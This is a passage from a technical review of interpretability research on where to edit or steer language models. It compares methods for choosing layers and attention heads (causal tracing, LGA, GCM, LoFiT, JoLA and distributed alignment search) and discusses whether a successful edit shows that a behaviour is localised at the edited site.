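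On a fact-checking dataset, SaLEM matched the 99% edit accuracy of ordinary MEND while editing one layer instead of three, and its editor needed 45,000 training steps instead of 55,000. SaLEM also scored slightly higher than ROME on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, but the two differ in both the layer edited and the editing method, so this result is little evidence about the choice of layer.

Datta and colleagues compared the selection methods with the editor held fixed. These are the rewrite accuracies for R-ROME on WikiBio, where the choice of layer matters most:

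| How the layer was chosen | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.882 | 0.682 |
| SaLEM | 0.406 | 0.840 | 0.815 |
| Length of new-answer gradient | 0.406 | 0.956 | 0.812 |
| LGA | 0.748 | 0.956 | 0.812 |
| Sweep on the proxy set | 0.826 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Best layer on the test set | 0.826 | 0.991 | 0.854 |

LGA beat tracing in all three models and closed between 43% and 76% of the gap between tracing and the best fixed layer. The sweep did better still, with only 30 proxy facts, but LGA ran 30 to over 60 times faster than the sweep in GPT-2 XL. Since the search only has to happen once per model and kind of fact, someone who plans thousands of edits might prefer the sweep.

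The third row of the table tests whether the old answer is needed. In Llama 2 and Gemma, the new-answer gradient alone gave the same scores as full LGA on every measure. The old answer helped only in GPT-2 XL, but by a large margin. Datta and colleagues conclude that the interaction between the two answers is important, but the evidence for this comes from one model on one dataset.

On other datasets the differences were smaller. Datta and colleagues combine accuracy, specificity and their other measures into an overall score. On zsRE, it came out as follows, with the random figure averaged over three layers:

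| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | LGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

In Gemma, the gain over tracing came with a loss of specificity, from 0.942 to 0.774.

They also tested three editors (R-ROME, ROME and EMMET) on four datasets in GPT-2 XL. LGA had the best overall score in eleven of the twelve combinations, with average gains of 1.9% over tracing and 29% over SaLEM. The exception was EMMET on WikiBio, where LGA's layer had slightly higher rewrite accuracy than the traced layer (0.843 against 0.826) but much lower specificity (0.279 against 0.389). On a fifth dataset, WikiRecent, SaLEM did slightly better than LGA with all three editors. LGA seems to be a good default that takes little compute, but its advantage over tracing is modest outside WikiBio.

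### Searching for a place to fine-tune

ROME-style editors change one particular matrix within a layer, so the search is only over layers. Fine-tuning can change any part of a layer. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) searched over both layers and parts of layers.

Earlier studies had fine-tuned the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved to the next, and later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues first corrected this by returning to ordinary training, with repeated passes over all the facts. For one standard fine-tuning method, this raised the success rate on 1,000 zsRE edits in Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Training on batches of facts instead of single facts then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

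The search kept training fixed and covered five sites in every layer: the whole layer, its attention, its full MLP, the MLP's up-projection matrix, and the MLP's down-projection matrix, which ROME edits. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, this required 160 separate fine-tuning runs. The same search also covered Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Almost every site gave near-perfect edit success. If success on the original prompt were the only criterion, there would be little to choose between them. The sites differed in two other ways:

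- Generalisation to reworded prompts was highest in early layers, around layers 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Changing a whole layer or a whole MLP generalised better than changing one matrix.
- General ability, measured on mathematics, knowledge and translation benchmarks, held up best when they changed a single MLP matrix, usually in a later layer.

Yang and colleagues prioritised general ability, reasoning that extra training examples can improve generalisation. They chose the down-projection at layer 22 for Llama, the whole of layer 23 for Mistral and the down-projection at layer 6 for Qwen. With 3,000 edits, the resulting method, LocFT-BF, had the highest edit success in all nine combinations of model and dataset, on average 34 percentage points above the next best method.

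A full search would take too much compute for a very large model, so the layer chosen for Qwen was carried over to larger versions by using either the same layer number or the same relative depth. With both rules, at least 98.6% of edits succeeded in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Since nearly every site gives high success, this is weak evidence that either rule finds the best layer.

Edits at this site also generalised better on some datasets than on others. In Qwen, LocFT-BF answered 74% of reworded zsRE prompts correctly but only 12% on CounterFact, where the test puts irrelevant text before the prompt. MEMIT scored 41% on the same CounterFact test. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual specificity test with general benchmarks, which may miss damage to closely related facts.

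### What early, middle and late layers learn

The best depth may also depend on what the model has to learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA adapters on five kinds of task: new words, new facts, rules about when to respond in a certain way, cause-and-effect rules, and multi-step procedures. In each run they placed the adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, or in all layers.

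The evaluation measured acquisition (correct answers on direct and reworded prompts), transfer (correct answers in new situations) and boundedness (not applying what was learned where it doesn't belong). Acquisition corresponds roughly to editing success, including on paraphrases, and boundedness to specificity.

For new words, adapting only the early layers nearly matched full adaptation on acquisition (97.2% against 99.7%) and beat it on boundedness (68.0% against 39.7%), but transfer was 44 points lower. For facts, adapting the early layers gave only 32.4% acquisition and 20.4% transfer, while adapting the late layers gave 52.1% and 63.1%. Full adaptation did much better on both measures, at 89.6% and 82.0%, but its boundedness was 24 points lower than that of the late layers.

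For behavioural rules, late layers were best for learning the response (93.1% acquisition), but middle layers were 22 points better for withholding it when the rule did not apply. Middle layers were also the best of the three regions for transferring causal rules and procedures.

Two differences may reconcile the late-layer advantage for facts with ROME's success in middle layers. ROME puts its change at the last subject token and relies on attention in later layers to move it to the end of the prompt. A LoRA adapter acts at every token, including the last, so it can change the answer directly in a late layer. The facts were also new and synthetic, so there was no old answer to replace.

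Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment in four other models. In all five models, late layers worked better than early ones for transferring facts, and middle layers worked better than late ones for withholding a behaviour. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in results (34%) than the kind of task did (25%). They had chosen the amount of training using Llama alone, which may account for some of the variation between models. The results support testing a few depths for each new model and task, but not a fixed rule that facts belong in late layers.

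### Choosing layers and heads for steering

Most work on steering vectors still chooses the layer by a sweep. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first steers at every layer with multipliers of +1 and −1, then tries several strengths in the nine layers around the one with the largest effect. The search uses separate validation questions, so that a layer is not chosen and evaluated on the same data. The choice of layer can determine whether steering helps at all. In *TopoSteer* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at layer 15 improved performance, while steering at early layers did almost nothing and steering at some other layers made performance worse.

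Layers can also be scored for steering with less compute. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applies the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer to see how well the concept can already be read from them. Across five models, this score correlated at 0.63 to 0.92 with how well steering worked at different layers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a ranker on the measured effects of steering single layers and uses it to choose layers for each new prompt.

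Attention heads are harder to sweep because there are hundreds of them, and behaviours such as writing in verse show up over a whole response, not in one token. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, rank heads by their effect on the probability of entire responses. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), works as follows:

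1. Write two prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and record the model's response to each.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace the output of one head with the output it had on the verse prompt.
3. Measure how strongly the model now favours the verse response over the prose response.
4. Repeat this for every head and every pair of prompts, then steer the heads with the highest average scores.

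For a head with output z, the score is

effect(z) = log P(verse response | prose prompt, z from verse prompt) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, z from verse prompt)

Testing every head by activation patching is slow. A faster version, attribution patching, estimates each head's effect by multiplying the gradient at the head's output by the difference between its outputs on a pair of prompts. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair to score every head.

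Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested GCM on three tasks: making a model refuse, making it less sycophantic and making it write in verse. They used three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, and compared GCM with choosing heads at random and with choosing them by linear probe. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a head's output whether the concept is present, and this baseline steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. Another language model judged the responses, which counted as successes only if they fully showed the concept and were relevant and fluent.

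They tried 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads for each setting. The average success rates, broken down by steering method, were:

| Steering method | GCM | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between average outputs | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Replace the output with the average verse output | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ReFT, which learns the change by training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
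| All three | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The second row describes the verse task. For the other tasks, the average comes from the prompts that produce the desired behaviour. These averages include many poor settings, so they show how easily each ranking leads to good steering more than the best result it can reach. Most of GCM's advantage over probes comes from the first method. In significance tests against the two baselines, at least one version of GCM did better in 94% of comparisons using that method, but in only 44% using ReFT.

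Probes may do worse because a head can contain information about a concept without affecting the response. But a better way of measuring that information may close some of the gap. *REAL* still selects heads or layers by how well their activations separate good responses from bad ones, but uses a small trained autoencoder instead of a linear probe. It improved truthfulness steering by 20% on average over the original probe method. Neither paper compares GCM with REAL directly.

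Choosing heads may not be necessary for simple behaviours. On some models and tasks, steering every head at normal strength worked about as well as steering a selected few more strongly, although it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. Steering heads chosen by the GCM rankings that found the smallest effective sets tended to cause the largest drops on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while steering all heads at low strength caused little loss.

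### Why a causal measure works here

Causal tracing and GCM both replace activations and measure the effect, yet tracing did little to predict which fact edits would succeed. The likely reason for the difference is that GCM's score comes close to testing the steering itself, one head at a time. On the prose prompt, GCM replaces a head's output with its verse output and checks whether verse becomes more likely. Steering then adds the average difference between verse and prose outputs to the same head. Tracing does not test a ROME edit in this way, because it checks only for the old answer.

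Two results from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues fit this explanation. First, they also ranked heads by setting each head's output to zero. This is a causal measure too, but it measures what the model needs rather than what would change its response. The heads chosen this way did no better than random ones, with an average success rate of 0.26. Second, GCM's advantage shrank with ReFT, which, like ROME, can learn a change unlike anything the head did before.

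The contrast also arises partly because the studies make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing explains differences between individual facts once the edit layer is known. GCM produces one ranking for a whole task and is compared with probes and random heads. Tracing has some value by that easier standard too, since traced layers beat random ones on zsRE.

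## Learning the site and the change together

GCM and the layer sweeps pick a site first and work out the change afterwards. This is awkward for attention heads, because the heads with the best individual scores do not necessarily make the best set, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, too many to test every combination. The alternative is to use gradient descent to learn both which heads to change and how to change them.

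### LoFiT selects heads, then starts again

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) took a step towards learning the site and the change together. It freezes the model's weights and trains small changes to the outputs of attention heads in two stages.

1. Every head gets a vector A of scaling factors, which turns its output z into (1 + A) ⊙ z, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. LoFiT trains these factors on the task, with an L1 penalty, and keeps the K heads with the longest vectors.
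2. LoFiT discards the scaling factors and trains a new offset vector for each of the K heads on the same data. The finished model adds these offsets at every token.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the selection matters by also training offsets on heads chosen in other ways, using about 3% of the heads each time. Averaged over three models and three tasks, accuracy was 73.4% with LoFiT's heads, 71.9% with heads chosen by linear probes and 69.4% with random heads. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, using heads selected for a different task lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points, but on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, random heads did about as well as selected ones.

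### JoLA puts a gate on every change

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, object that LoFiT needs someone to set the number of heads and cannot revise its choice during the second stage. It also selects heads by scaling them but then edits them by adding an offset. Their method, JoLA, trains everything at once. Each head has a multiplicative vector m and an additive vector a, and each vector has its own gate, a number between 0 and 1:

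z′ = (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

In a simplified example, a head's output has two entries (in Llama 3.1 8B it has 128), with z = (2, −1), m = (0.5, −0.2) and a = (0.3, 0.4).

| Multiplicative gate g_m | Additive gate g_a | New output z′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, −1) |
| 0 | 1 | (2.3, −0.6) |
| 1 | 0 | (3, −0.8) |
| 1 | 1 | (3.3, −0.4) |

The head behaves as it did before when both gates are closed. Opening both changes the first entry to 1.5 × 2 + 0.3 = 3.3 and the second to 0.8 × (−1) + 0.4 = −0.4.

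A plain on-off switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a small change in a parameter either flips the switch or does nothing. JoLA therefore uses Hard-Concrete gates, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, designed for pruning networks. Each gate has one trainable number, log α, and draws a fresh value during training as follows:

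1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed temperature.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, using 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The last two steps make values of exactly 0 or 1 common. Draws that land in between still carry a gradient back to log α. JoLA sets the temperature β to 0.33. With this value and the stretch above, a draw of u = 0.6 gives a gate of 0 if log α is −3 and 1 if log α is 3.

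The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula, σ(log α − β log(0.1/1.1)). It comes to about 0.10 for log α = −3 and 0.98 for log α = 3. JoLA adds up these probabilities over all heads, which gives the expected number of open gates, and includes the sum in its loss:

L = cross-entropy on the task + λ Σ [P(g_m ≠ 0) + P(g_a ≠ 0)]

In the example, moving both of a head's gates from log α = −3 to log α = 3 raises the sum from 0.20 to 1.96. This lowers the total loss only if the head's changes reduce the cross-entropy by more than 1.76λ. The penalty depends on how many gates are open and not on how large the vectors are, whereas an L1 penalty also shrinks the values it keeps.

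All gates start open. When Lai and colleagues tracked them during training on a set of science questions, more and more closed. After training, JoLA fixes each gate at its expected value and ignores those close to zero.

### Results with 200 examples

Lai and colleagues trained each method on 200 examples per task. They compared JoLA with LoFiT, LoRA and *ReFT* (2024), applying ReFT to hidden states at layers set in advance. The scores below are averages over eight commonsense reasoning datasets, the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, and four text-generation datasets. BLEU measures overlap with a reference text.

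| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B, generation (BLEU) | Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.70 | 40.00 | 12.56 | 78.65 |
| LoFiT | 56.19 | 27.76 | 11.88 | 69.93 |
| ReFT | 65.95 | 40.89 | 12.60 | 72.69 |
| LoRA | 66.58 | 42.07 | 13.27 | 78.28 |
| JoLA | 70.55 | 47.00 | 17.07 | 82.40 |

JoLA also beat LoRA on all six tasks that they tried with Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

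The baselines in this comparison are weaker than they could be. Each baseline score is an average over five hyperparameter settings rather than the best of them, and Lai and colleagues describe this averaging only for the baselines. LoFiT scores 12 points below the untrained model on MMLU-Pro, although it roughly matched LoRA in Yin and colleagues' own experiments. The table therefore shows that JoLA works without much tuning, which is useful to someone with only 200 examples. It is less clear that JoLA finds better heads than a well-tuned LoFiT would.

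The ablations, on six tasks, test the gates more directly. JoLA did better with gates than without them, and better with separate gates for m and a than with one gate for both. It also beat three methods of selecting heads from pruning research. Lai and colleagues suggest that changing some heads can help in a way that generalises, while changing others disrupts the model. However, removing the gates also means training vectors for every head on the same 200 examples, so the gates may help partly by limiting overfitting. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen heads would separate these explanations, but the ablations do not include one.

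LoFiT selects heads by scaling but edits them with offsets, and this mismatch may not hurt its performance. When Yin and colleagues instead selected heads by the length of trained offsets, average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 69.9%. They suspect that scaling overfits less because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared a learned choice of heads with random ones in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They added a concept vector at one of ten token positions and asked the model which position had changed, if any. They then trained a binary mask to choose exactly 32 heads, so that replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a run without the vector would make the model report no change. A second mask did the reverse. Both masks had larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. Training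 chose only the heads, since the replacement outputs came from real runs. LoFiT, like ReFT in the GCM experiments, also trains the change, which may be why its random heads trailed its selected heads by only four points.

JoLA's loss rewards correct answers and closed gates. It has no term for what a head did before training, so a head's gate may stay open just because adding a vector there is an easy way to change the answer, even if the head doesn't normally compute the behaviour.

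### Distributed alignment search

An older method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction by testing a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm the network might be following, and DAS then looks for a part of the network's state that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables.

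The test is a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from its run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). If that part holds the variable, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

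h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping in the source's value of x₁ should change the answer to "true". Copying neuron h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", so neither variable seems to be stored in a single neuron. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate exactly x₁. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.08, which is "true".

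In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay frozen. If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the swap is

h′ = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

Training adjusts P, usually with a cross-entropy loss, so that the output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the output matches the prediction. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal), DAS reached 100%, compared with 60% for the best result from a search over groups of neurons.

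The researcher still has to set the layer and the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes the size trainable as well. Like JoLA's gates, its soft mask turns a yes-or-no choice about each dimension into one that gradient descent can adjust. The paper tests the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, which judged whether a price lies between two bounds with 85% accuracy. An algorithm that checks each bound separately correctly predicted Alpaca's output after up to 86% of swaps, against 70% and 72% for two other algorithms that would also solve the task.

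### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

DAS comes closer than JoLA to checking how the model normally works, because the values it swaps come from real runs. But training can still find effects the model does not normally produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared learned subspaces with the simplest alternative, copying the entire state from the source at the same site. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a single learned direction just before the output shifted the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as copying the whole state did.

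Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has three times the total effect, the rest of the state must have about twice the total effect in the opposite direction. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training with it favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept DAS the same but trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared. With cross-entropy, DAS also found effects at sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

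*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the source and 0 on the base, but later layers ignore it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 on both inputs. Copying the whole state changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same. The source minus the base is (1, 0), which projects onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 as (0.5, 0.5). Swapping along the diagonal therefore sets the second coordinate to 0.5, which it never is on either input, and the output changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute this explanation for at least one published case.

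More flexible searches succeed even more easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the map between state and algorithm can be any function, near-perfect interchange accuracy is possible even in randomly initialised networks. Wu and colleagues also ran their linear method on an untrained network. It scored up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% when they varied the prompts. Testing on new prompts and comparing with a whole-state copy are therefore useful checks on a learned site. One could check JoLA's heads by copying their outputs between runs, as GCM does, but Lai and colleagues do not report such a test.

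### A learned gate against sycophancy

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) combine a learned gate with a separate causal test of the sites in *THESIS-MoE*. They work on mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer contains many smaller networks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. They count an answer as sycophantic only if the user's stated belief changes it. For each multiple-choice question, they calculate a margin, the logit of the answer that agrees with the user minus the logit of the other answer, with and without the belief in the prompt. The "belief push" is the margin with the belief minus the margin without it, so margins of 1.5 and 0.5 give a push of 1.0.

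Before training any gates, they swapped activations between matching prompts with and without the belief. A component passed if removing the belief's activation reduced the push and inserting it produced one. Only eight to thirteen attention heads passed in each of three models, all in middle to late layers.

For each component they also computed a belief direction d, the average difference between its activations with and without the belief. The learned gate controls how much of this direction to subtract from the component's output o, given its activation h:

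m(h) = σ(θ + w · h)

o′ = o − (1 − m(h)) c d

where c sets the strength. A value of m near 1 leaves the component alone. JoLA's gates are the same for every input after training, whereas this one can act strongly on one prompt and hardly at all on another. The direction stays fixed, so training learns where and how much to subtract.

The loss has four terms, which penalise the effect of the belief on the answer, changes to answers when the prompt contains no belief, mistakes on factual questions, and changes to the model's general output. No term penalises the number of components edited, but a few still ended up accounting for most of the edit.

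Hassani and colleagues compared the gate with two simpler edits. Constant subtraction removes the same amount of d every time. Conditional subtraction removes d in proportion to how much is present, and needs no gate training. The table shows the share of the belief push that each method removed. The figures in brackets are scores on the mathematics test GSM8K, as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

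| Edit | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42% (72%) | 31% (65%) | 38% (75%) |
| Conditional subtraction | 77% (100%) | 87% (92%) | 60% (103%) |
| Learned gate | 90% (115%) | 63% (111%) | 32% (115%) |

The gate removed the most sycophancy in OLMoE, but conditional subtraction removed more in the other two models. In those two, the gate did less damage to TruthfulQA scores, while conditional subtraction cut Granite's score to 66% of its original value. Both methods lowered MMLU scores to between 80% and 89% of their original values. The edits act only on the token where the model chooses its answer, so these results do not cover sycophancy in longer replies.

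Hassani and colleagues trained the gate three times per model, each time with newly sampled data and a newly initialised gate, to test whether the chosen sites were an accident of one training run. Much the same components carried the edit each time, and the researchers conclude that the location is a property of the model. The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but all three runs used the same objective and belief directions, so they would also select the same components if those were merely easy to edit. The activation swaps are better evidence that these components carry the effect of the belief.

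How strongly the agreement between runs counts as evidence also depends on which components the gate could act on. Hassani and colleagues say the selected version started from all attention blocks, MoE blocks and heads, and report that it settled on the components that the swaps had identified. Elsewhere they write that every intervention acts only on those components. If so, some of the agreement would result from that restriction.

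Learned sites may also depend on which other edits are active. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) applies several steering vectors at once, each with gates that take the current residual stream as input. The other vectors change this stream, so a gate trained alone receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The paper therefore trains the gates for each combination of behaviours together, with all the steering vectors active.

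## What a successful edit shows about where a behaviour is stored

Researchers often edit a site that a probe or a trace points to and, if the behaviour changes as intended, take this as evidence that the model stores or computes the behaviour there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference by taking a case where the evidence looked very strong and repeating the edit at randomly chosen sites.

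### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

The case comes from a steering method. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted to make Meta's LLaMA 7B and its fine-tuned descendants more truthful. They ran the model on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, followed by true or false answers, and trained a linear probe on each attention head's output to tell the two apart. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, changing each head's output z to

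z′ = z + α σ θ

where θ is the direction from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues make no claim to understand what the intervention does inside the model, but a result like this is easy to read as a sign that truthfulness is located in those heads.

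Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, steering the 16 heads with the best probes out of 1,024. Their score multiplies average truthfulness by average informativeness, so a model cannot do well by refusing to comment. For comparison, they made sixteen random draws of 16 heads and steered each set with vectors computed in the same way. Steering the heads chosen by probes gave much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

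Next they replaced the steering vector with the best edit they could find. TruthfulQA supplies true and false answers to the same question, so they could use preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Their training objective, IPO, compares the edited model's probabilities π with the original model's probabilities π₀:

r = log [π(true answer) / π₀(true answer)] − log [π(false answer) / π₀(false answer)]

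loss = Σ (r − 1/(2τ))²

The quantity r measures how far the edit has shifted the model towards the true answer. The loss is lowest when r equals a fixed target, so training stops increasing r once it reaches that target. With τ = 0.1, one of the five values tested, the target is 5. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 150.

The edit is a rank-one change to the matrix through which a layer's heads write to the residual stream. It acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Wang and Veitch confine the edit to certain heads by setting the vector it writes to zero for all the others.

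Training with all heads available gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original steering method. Training with only the 16 heads chosen by probing did about as well. In many cases, training with 16 random heads also did about as well, even though steering those same heads had looked useless.

Sixteen heads may be enough to control almost anything. To check, Wang and Veitch sampled 24 heads at random and trained an edit on each one alone. Five of these edits worked as well as an edit trained on all heads, and none of the five heads had a particularly accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of Alpaca's heads could each match the all-head edit, though with only 24 draws the real number could easily be half or twice that. The other 19 edits did worse, so the choice of head still matters when an edit can use only one.

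### Why random heads looked worse at first

The probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. Suppose a head's average output is the same for true and false answers. A linear probe will probably do badly on that head, and steering along the difference between the two averages will achieve nothing because that difference is only sampling noise. Some other vector, added to the same head, might still make the model truthful, but subtracting averages cannot find it. The first comparison therefore showed where this way of making vectors works, which is useful to someone who plans to steer with it, but it gave little evidence about which heads can control truthfulness.

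This fits the earlier results on choosing heads for steering. Choosing heads with GCM rather than at random helped most when the intervention added a difference of averages, and helped less when the change was trained with ReFT.

Even with the trained edits, the probe-chosen heads scored slightly higher than random ones on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, since a model can give a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one and still write neither. They do not treat the difference as rigorous evidence of localisation. It may also have arisen because the probes learned from the same kind of fixed answers that the multiple-choice test scores.

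The experiment covers one behaviour in one fairly small model. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, they restrict which heads the edit writes through, but its strength can depend on the outputs of every head in the same layer. The strength of an edit that writes through a random head could therefore depend on another head in that layer that does track truthfulness. They mention the option of a constant strength, which would have ruled this out. The result still shows that an edit need not write through the probe-chosen heads, but it is weaker evidence that a random head is sufficient by itself.

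### Editing through a dormant pathway

One possible explanation for why an edit can work at an unrelated site is the mechanism described earlier for learned directions, from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. They call one part of such a direction disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the other part dormant, because it could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

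Suppose an MLP layer's hidden activation has two coordinates, and the layer's output matrix is W = (0, 1), so that only the second coordinate reaches the residual stream. The activation is (−1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Colosseum. The layer outputs 0 in both cases, and the model gets the city from somewhere else. But an output of 1, if the layer ever produced it, would push the model towards "Rome". These are the results of copying different parts of the Colosseum's activation into the Eiffel Tower run:

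| Part copied | New activation | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the last row, the two activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that component to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to both activations the model actually produces. A researcher who tried only the diagonal might conclude that the layer stores each landmark's city along the diagonal.

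Real MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions and the layer writes to a residual stream with 768, so the output matrix maps a subspace with at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions to zero.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one of the names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small completes these with the other name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name position in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows what percentage of the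 model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Site | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects, as expected if the model uses the direction. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about name position, so the search can find an effective direction even where no such information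 is stored.

### Reading fact edits the same way

A rank-one edit can use a dormant pathway too. In the two-coordinate example, adding (−1, 0) to W gives (−1, 1), and the Eiffel Tower's activation now produces an output of 1. The edit makes the model favour "Rome" although the layer never held the tower's location. All it needed was an activation that identifies the tower. (With only two coordinates the edit also changes the Colosseum's output, but a real layer has thousands of dimensions in which to keep subjects apart.)

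Makelov and colleagues tested this reading on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. For each edit, they built an intervention on a single direction of the MLP's hidden activation that matched the edit as closely as possible. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention and the edit were very similar on every measure they used. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They also showed the converse, that for any swap along one direction that changes a fact, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect on the layer's output at that token.

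They therefore expect that rank-one edits can work in most MLP layers between the components that handle a fact, whether or not the edited layer helps to recall it. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where ROME works. It is fine for an edit to use a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success does not show that the layer stored the fact. The explanation is incomplete, because the close match begins just above layer 18, where ROME's edits generalised best.

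### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects reflect how networks represent information and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that the model uses can also have a disconnected part.

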